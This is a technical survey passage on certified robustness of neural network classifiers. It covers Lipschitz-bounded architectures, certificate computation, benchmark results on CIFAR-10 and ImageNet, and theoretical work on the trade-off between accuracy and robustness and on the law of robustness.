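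Penalising a network at sampled points does not guarantee a bound on its Lipschitz constant. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, proved that a robust classifier stays robust when it is placed on top of a network with a limited Lipschitz constant around the image. To train such a network, they added random noise to each training image and penalised the network if its output moved further than the image had. The theorem requires the limit to hold for every nearby image, but the penalty is computed at only one random neighbour at a time. Random changes seldom come close to the worst case, so the condition can fail even when the penalty is zero. They tested the trained model only with the one-step attack.

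### Multiplying the layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, but an upper bound is easy to find. Suppose a network applies layer $f_1$ and then layer $f_2$, with constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. For any two inputs,

$$\|f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(x'))\| \le L_2\,\|f_1(x)-f_1(x')\| \le L_2 L_1\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two values further apart. In the L2 norm, the constant of a linear layer $Wx+b$ is the largest singular value of $W$, or its spectral norm, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector.

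Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind in 2013 and found them very large. In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants can be far above the true constant because different layers stretch different directions. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

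A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is called orthogonal. It preserves the length of every vector, and so does any product of orthogonal matrices. Most designs therefore limit every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 and make the linear layers as close to orthogonal as possible.

### From the bound to a certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the list of class scores, with $F_y$ the highest. If a change $\delta$ moves this list by a Euclidean distance $\ell$, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,\ell$, which happens when one score falls by $\ell/\sqrt2$ and the other rises by the same amount. A network with constant $L$ has $\ell \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

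$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a gap of 0.5 and a constant of 1, the radius is 0.354. Calculating it takes a single pass through the network, whereas certificates from randomised smoothing require random sampling.

Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a gap of 0.2 between the top two scores is enough to guarantee the prediction within that radius. An attacker limited to this radius can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels, 1,296 values by one level each, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a level. This is small compared with the attacks of 8 levels per value used in many tests of adversarial training, which can be up to twelve times as large in Euclidean distance.

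A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can have one too. If the network calls a cat a dog with a gap of 0.5, that answer has the same radius, 0.354, as a correct answer with the same gap. The lopsided spam filter blocks the charity's appeal with a score of 3, and its certificate of 0.71 guarantees that slightly different versions of the appeal get blocked too. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a certificate of unlimited size. Certified robust accuracy leaves out wrong predictions, but calculating it requires labels, which nobody has when the system is in use. Brau and colleagues see no current method that comes close to certifying correctness.

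### Three ways to enforce the bound

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a penalty. For each weight matrix $W$ they add

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

to the training loss, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when every singular value is 1. With the right step size, a gradient step on it changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But the classification loss pulls the weights away again at every update, and there is only time for a few corrections in between. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, with no guarantee that the constant is at most 1.

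A parameterisation can guarantee that a layer's weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer uses $W = \Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ returns only matrices with no singular value above 1. Spectral normalisation, introduced in 2018, divides a matrix by its largest singular value. This takes little compute, but it turns singular values of 2 and 0.2 into 1 and 0.1, so the layer shrinks anything encoded in the weaker direction tenfold.

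Orthogonal layers avoid the shrinkage by setting all the singular values to 1. One choice is $\Phi(\theta) = \exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. In two dimensions, $\theta-\theta^\top$ contains one free number, and the exponential is a rotation by that number of radians. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because a small set of weights defines a very large matrix that acts on the whole image. Some methods apply a Fourier transform, which splits that matrix into a small one for each frequency. The network has to evaluate $\Phi$ at every training step, but for most methods a developer can compute $W$ once after training and store it.

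The bound can also go into the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step adds something to an orthogonal matrix, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply instead:

$$W \leftarrow W\exp(\Delta), \qquad \Delta^\top = -\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ comes from the gradient and the step size. Both factors are orthogonal, so the product is too. The exponential is expensive to compute exactly, but training a large network takes small steps, and for small $\Delta$ the first few terms of its series are nearly enough. Once per pass through the training data, the method removes the small errors that have built up.

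This optimiser needs square matrices and doesn't work directly on convolutions, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Instead, each block shifts some of the internal values one position up, down, left or right, which lets neighbouring positions exchange information. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20 points.

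### Why the loss must reward large gaps

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can classify every training image correctly with a gap of only 0.01 between the top two class scores. Its certificates are then valid, but their radius of 0.007 is too small to be useful. A large gap doesn't help either if the Lipschitz constant is also large. Brau and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 image towards the nearest wrong answer of a standard network, and the gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

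Once the constant is fixed, training can lengthen a certificate only by widening the gap. One suitable loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon - M\big),$$

where $M$ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. It is positive for every image without a certificate of size $\varepsilon$, including images that the network already classifies correctly. A common alternative subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so the correct class must win by a clear margin. Some newer losses reduce the reward for gaps that are already comfortably large, which lets training concentrate on images it can still bring above the threshold.

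### The absolute-value problem

The early networks had disappointing certificates, and Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, blamed the product bound. Their example is the function $|x|$, whose slope is never steeper than 1. A ReLU network computes it as

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x,-x)$ and the second adds the two results. In the L-infinity norm, these layers have Lipschitz constants of 1 and 2, so the product bound is 2, twice the true constant.

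No arrangement of plain ReLU layers can represent $|x|$ with a product bound below 2. Huster and colleagues proved that, along any straight line through the input space, the absolute changes in the output's slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends total at most $2k$ for a network with a product bound of $k$. For $|x|$ the total is $2+1+1=4$, so $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with nine corners and slopes of 1 and −1 needs a bound of at least 10, so the network's certificates are at most a tenth of the size that the function's actual Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow.

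On MNIST, increasing the penalty on the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant enlarged the certified region at first. The region then stopped growing while accuracy on unaltered images fell, and adding layers helped little. Results on training images were similar, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data rather than overfitted.

They also showed that a Lipschitz limit does not in itself prevent accurate, robust classification. If images of different classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with a limited constant classifies them all correctly and withstands every change smaller than $c/2$. About 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so such a function could certify them at a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times 36/255. But it memorises the images, so it would probably do badly on new ones.

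Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, kept the product bound and replaced the ReLU. A ReLU that receives a negative value passes no gradient back, and layers with a constant of 1 cannot make up the loss. They proved that if a network of such layers uses ReLUs and has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. This result is for the L2 norm. (Huster and colleagues had extended their own argument to L2 with an inequality between matrix norms that isn't true in general.)

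The replacement, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it doesn't shrink them or the gradient. To compute $|x|$, one layer produces $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a final layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Every step has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is exact. Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for L-infinity limits on the weights and doesn't automatically carry over to the L2 limits that most certificates use.

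ReLUs can work after all if the network adds each layer's result to its input. The formula

$$|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is a layer of this residual kind, and its constant is 1 when one analyses the layer as a whole. Bounding the two parts separately would give 3. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that residual ReLU networks can also approximate every such function. Another reply was to calculate the bound more carefully. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a method that is provably tighter than multiplying the layers, but concedes that any single constant for a whole network can be conservative.

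The objection therefore applies to plain stacks of ReLU layers but not to better designs. The remaining problem is that one constant has to cover the network's steepest point, even if the network is much flatter around most images. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with its Lipschitz constant limited to 128 and could certify only 0.8% of the test images at a distance of 36/255. Yet AutoAttack, allowed more than three times that distance, left 32.8% of the test images correctly classified. An attack can miss adversarial examples, but most of the difference probably comes from the certificate being loose.

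### Certified accuracy on photographs

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. The earlier networks in the table differ mainly in their layers. The Cayley network and BRONet use orthogonal convolutions, while AOL and SLL use nearly orthogonal layers. None of these runs used extra training images.

| Network | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
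|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 rose by nearly 12 points in five years, and ordinary accuracy also rose. At a radius of 108/255, the older AOL and SLL networks, whose training favours large gaps between class scores on fewer images, still have higher certified accuracy.

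Making LipNeXt even larger raised its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy, a sign that the dataset's 50,000 training images were too few. Hu and colleagues therefore added images generated by a diffusion model. Trained with these images, a version with 512 million weights reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the figures were 63.6% and 55.2%.

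The generated images helped every design. Networks built with seven kinds of layer, all trained with these images, reached between 76.4% and 78.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Cayley network reached 77.7%, against 61.4% for the original version of 2021. The data, the loss and the rest of the architecture therefore seem to matter more than the formula that keeps a layer's constant at 1. More data brings diminishing returns, though, as each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, according to work that Brau and colleagues cite.

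ImageNet is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii below.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
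| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has 23 times as many weights as the best BRONet but beats it by only half a percentage point at a radius of 36/255, although LipNeXt was trained without generated images. Its lead is larger at a radius of 1, but even a change of that size alters each value by only two-thirds of a brightness level when spread evenly across a standard-size photograph. Randomised smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy, having reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, but each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

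### Errors in the certifier

In theory, a Lipschitz certificate has no chance of error, but a program has to calculate it. Most programs estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1% too low for each of 20 layers, the product of the norms is 18% too low and every certified radius is 22% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above.

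An audit by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, a well-known design from 2021. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save time, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 only if rounding errors are controlled throughout the pipeline.

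### Confidence and the constant

A tight limit on the Lipschitz constant also makes a network underconfident. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 0.5, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives the higher-scoring class only 62%, even if such predictions are nearly always right. Chiron and colleagues measured this underconfidence with the calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

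The LiST training method adjusts the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the divisor $T$ for the network's scores that gives the best probabilities on held-out images, then divides the limit by $T$. This loosens the limit for an underconfident network and tightens it for an overconfident one, until $T$ settles at 1. On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35 regardless of its starting value.

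| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Calibration error | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed at 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 55.9% |
| Limit fixed at 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 62.1% |
| Limit fixed at 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 30.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| LiST with an offset in the loss | 76.9% | 1.2% | 63.1% |

Chiron and colleagues call the calibrated limit a principled balance between accuracy and robustness. It's hard to see why the limit that gives good probabilities should also give the right balance, since a limit of 4 certifies almost twice as many images. As they show, dividing all the scores by $T$ after training also divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$, so every certificate stays the same. A developer could therefore train with a limit of 4, rescale the scores and have both reasonable probabilities and 62.1% certified accuracy. LiST removes the need to search for a limit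 and rescale separately, which is more a practical advantage than a gain in robustness.

### Labelling pixels and finding objects

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so an attacker may try to change many answers at once. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, worked out how many can change. Each pixel has its own radius $R_i$ from the gap between its top two scores. To alter a set of pixels, an attacker with a total budget of $\varepsilon$ needs

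$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

In the worst case, pixels change in order of increasing radius until the budget runs out. If every pixel has a radius of 0.01 and the budget is 0.1, at most 100 pixels can change.

On Cityscapes street scenes, the Lipschitz-bounded network guaranteed that 81.8% of pixels would be labelled correctly at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing reached 83.1% and 84.8%, but took about a minute per image. The guarantee was much weaker for a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. At a budget of 0.1, it guaranteed only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels. The real worst case may be milder, because the calculation assumes that an attacker can produce any combination of output changes within the limit.

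Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, don't yet have Lipschitz certificates. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) limits the Lipschitz constant of the layers that recognise objects but not of the part that positions the boxes, so the network's robustness can be shown only in tests. The table gives a standard detection score out of 100, before and after a 40-step attack on the recognition part.

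| Images | L2 size of attack | Ordinary detector | LipSSD | Ordinary, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 3 | 78.7 | 56.6 | 1.8 | 16.6 |
| Road traffic (KITTI) | 1 | 79.8 | 76.8 | 22.9 | 65.3 |
| Airport runways (LARD) | 1 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 2.6 | 22.4 |

The limit lowers scores only slightly on traffic and runways, but by 22 points on the more varied everyday photographs. Lébé and colleagues also combined adversarial training with a looser version of their limit, and tested it on everyday objects at an attack size of 5. Against the attack used in training, the combination scored 13.2, compared with 16.8 for adversarial training alone. Against an attack that changes objects' labels, which neither network had trained on, it scored 53.7, compared with 38.4. One would hope for this result from a limit that isn't tailored to any particular attack,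 though all the attacks were gradient-based and the scores are upper bounds.

### Transformers

LipNeXt grew to two billion weights without attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For each position in a sequence, attention computes a weighted average over all positions, and the weights depend on products of the inputs. Consider three positions with one number each, 0, $c$ and $-c$, and set all the trained weights to 1. The output at the first position is

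$$\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{x_1x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_1x_k}}.$$

At $x_1=0$ the three weights are equal and the output is 0. A slight increase in $x_1$ shifts weight from $-c$ to $c$ by an amount proportional to $c$, and the average multiplies that shift by $c$ again. The slope is $(2c^2+1)/3$, which is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. Because the slope keeps growing with $c$, no constant bounds it for all inputs.

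Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the size of its inputs is bounded, or if a suitable function replaces the dot product of queries and keys. One proposal uses their squared distance, but the resulting bound grows with sequence length. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, can also have a very large Lipschitz constant because it divides by the standard deviation of its inputs, which can be close to zero.

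In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of small language models throughout training. A model with a constant below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On text from the internet, which is more varied, a model with 145 million weights and a constant below 10 reached 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to $10^{264}$. With that bound, even a gap of 1,000 between the top two scores gives a certificate smaller than $10^{-261}$. The model's true constant is probably far lower, but the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of it.

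The limits did make training more stable, and the models trained without layer normalisation and other usual safeguards. Brau and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilising training than to certification. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, they point to a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures changes by the number of edits instead of Euclidean length. It certifies in a single pass how many edits a text can undergo without changing the classifier's answer.

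## Whether smoothness costs accuracy, 2018 onwards

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Lipschitz-bounded networks classified fewer unaltered images correctly than good ordinary networks do, and adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on such images too. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether this loss of accuracy comes from the data, in which case no training method can avoid it, or from the training methods.

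### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the cost is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

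Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs and $\eta$ is 0.03. Each weak input has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.06 can move that mean to $-0.03y$, so that its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly affects $x_1$, which is always 1 or −1.

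Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ against this attack. In ordinary data, the strong input disagrees with the weak ones in about 5% of examples, and a very accurate classifier must follow the weak inputs in nearly all of them. The attack creates the same disagreement in 95% of examples, but now the weak inputs are wrong. Following the strong input when they disagree therefore raises robust accuracy by 19 times as much as it lowers ordinary accuracy. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

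More data does not remove the limit, which applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities. For a linear support vector machine, ordinary training provably gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. The adversarially trained classifier withstands small shifts because it relies on a single input, so deleting that input would reduce its accuracy to chance. The earlier example with one strong and a hundred weak inputs had the same conflict between withstanding shifts and withstanding deletion, but its strong input always indicated the correct class, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy.

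Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training on only the pixels most closely related to the label gave a robust classifier, and adding pixels more weakly related to it raised accuracy but lowered robustness. For neural networks, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the full datasets were used.

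### Useful patterns that people can't see

The constructed problem matters in practice only if real images contain something like its weak inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They called any function $f$ of the input a feature, which is broader than a single input dimension. With $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

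$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favour an animal's ears over an invisible texture that works equally well.

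In the central experiment, the researchers chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

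| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the training images' visible content consistently predicts the wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible content would label dogs in the test set as cats. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the small alterations that also helps to classify ordinary images.

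One objection is that the alterations might contain traces of visible, robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh's finding that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment. The traces can't easily explain the last row, where the robust features point strongly to the wrong class.

Not all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns. Nakkiran constructed some that could not be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. A defence could presumably remove them without losing useful information.

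Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until both images produced matching internal values in an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the adjusted images had good standard accuracy and substantial robustness. When they repeated the procedure using the internal values of a normally trained network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

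These experiments are good evidence that networks use fragile patterns and that these patterns carry real information. They don't prove that a robust classifier must be less accurate, because robust features might be sufficient on their own. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a problem in which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

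### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that such a classifier also exists for standard image collections. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, using the L-infinity norm and a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

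| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Any two images of different classes are more than twice the attack size apart, so no permitted attack can move them to the same point. The measurements exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

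Huster and colleagues had already pointed out that a gap between classes makes a robust classifier possible. The proof by Yang and colleagues uses a classifier that chooses the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. If different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, any change smaller than $r$ leaves an image closest to its own class. The function is also smooth, because the distance to a class can't change by more than the image does. On CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, or about 27 brightness levels, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 8.

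This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. In their setup, the weak inputs follow overlapping bell curves, so the classes are not separated, and the attack has to be large enough to reverse those inputs.

However, constructing the classifier in the proof requires every possible member of each class, including images nobody has taken. Separation between classes also implies little about whether a method can learn to predict them. When Yang and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random as a control, the smallest distances between classes were still 0.125 and 0.098, well above twice the attack size. The theorem would therefore give a perfectly robust classifier for these meaningless labels too, although no method could learn to predict them on new images.

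Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks on the test images. The CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of those images correctly, and 99.99% under attack. This shows that networks can represent such a classifier, but not that training can find it without using the test images.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist yet be hard to learn. Every problem in the family it constructs has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. The sign of one input always gives the correct label, so a simple linear method learns to classify perfectly from that input. The same method may not find the robust classifier, which may take much more data to learn. Human vision, often cited as proof that accurate, robust classification is possible, doesn't show that a network can learn it from 50,000 labelled images.

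### Smooth on the training images

If classifiers can be both accurate and smooth, existing training methods must be failing to find them. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using a ten-step projected gradient descent attack that could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels. They also searched near each test image for the steepest change in the network's outputs. The last column gives the average of the steepest changes found, which is a lower bound because the search can miss the steepest direction.

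| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Local steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Local linearisation | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% | 95 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |

Adversarially trained networks reached 93.5% robust accuracy on their training images but less than half that on new ones. This strongly supports the view that much of the problem is generalisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found the same failure to generalise in gradient norms.

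Yang and colleagues conclude that the most robust methods are also the smoothest. This is broadly right, although the gradient-penalised network was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one but had half its robust accuracy, perhaps because the gaps between its class scores were smaller. Gradient penalties may also be able to achieve higher robust accuracy than this, since Finlay and Oberman had reached 41.3% at the same attack size with a different norm and network.

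### Adding dropout to smoothness training

Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, so Yang and colleagues added it to the smoothness methods, at a rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the result without dropout, then with it. Robust self-training here means training on a weighted sum of the ordinary and adversarial losses.

| Images and training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local steepness |
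|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.9% → 96.7% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 150 → 152 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 17 → 12 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.8% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 63.2% | 5.2 → 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8% → 93.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 426 → 384 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 26 → 32 |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 24 → 34 |
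| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 13 → 8 |

Dropout gave ordinarily trained networks no useful gain in robustness, as in the earlier tests. Combined with TRADES, it improved robustness on both datasets and slightly raised ordinary accuracy. The gains persisted under a stronger attack that tried each wrong class in turn, where adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.1% to 49.7%. Dropout therefore seems to help the smoothness a network learns from another method carry over to new images.

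With the two other methods on CIFAR-10, dropout made the networks steeper and slightly less robust, contrary to Yang and colleagues' summary that it makes all the methods smoother. It narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in every case, but the gap can narrow because training accuracy falls. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy shrank by 16 percentage points, 12 from lower accuracy on the training images and 4 from higher accuracy on the test images.

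Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The experiment included no tests with inputs deleted, so it does not show whether the combined method also spreads reliance across inputs. It is still the most direct evidence on using dropout and smoothness training together, and it supports the combination only with certain methods.

### The law of robustness

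Another possible reason for the cost is that the networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and a model with $p$ parameters fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise. Then, apart from constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

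$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, but its Lipschitz constant must be of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data by which a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Suppose the labels are random, half 1 and half −1. A fixed function with constant $L$ can't often be near both values, so the chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, $p$ must be about $nd/L^2$ or more, which rearranges to the law.

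About $nd$ parameters are also enough in the cases Bubeck and Sellke consider. A model can place a smooth bump around each training example, with a height equal to the example's label. It then needs to store only $d$ coordinates and one label per example, or $n(d+1)$ numbers in all. Training a large robust network and then training a small one to copy it does not avoid the law of robustness, because the original network's size can improve the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor. Stopping training before the model fits the noise can avoid it.

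CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so $nd$ is about 154 million parameters. This is only a rough guide to the network size needed, because the theorem's constants and the noise level of the labels are unknown. The effective dimension of images is also lower than the number of inputs, since neighbouring pixels are similar and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had the same effective dimension, the requirement would fall to about 2 million parameters.

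Their own comparison with MNIST is more encouraging. They assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts the number of parameters needed at 1 million to 10 million. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. They call the comparison "highly speculative", and it also compares a law about accuracy on training data with measurements of robustness on test images.

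The original proof limits the size of the weights, and three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited weights. Each ReLU puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel each other. A bound on the function's slope therefore limits every crease, so very large weights don't help the network break the law.

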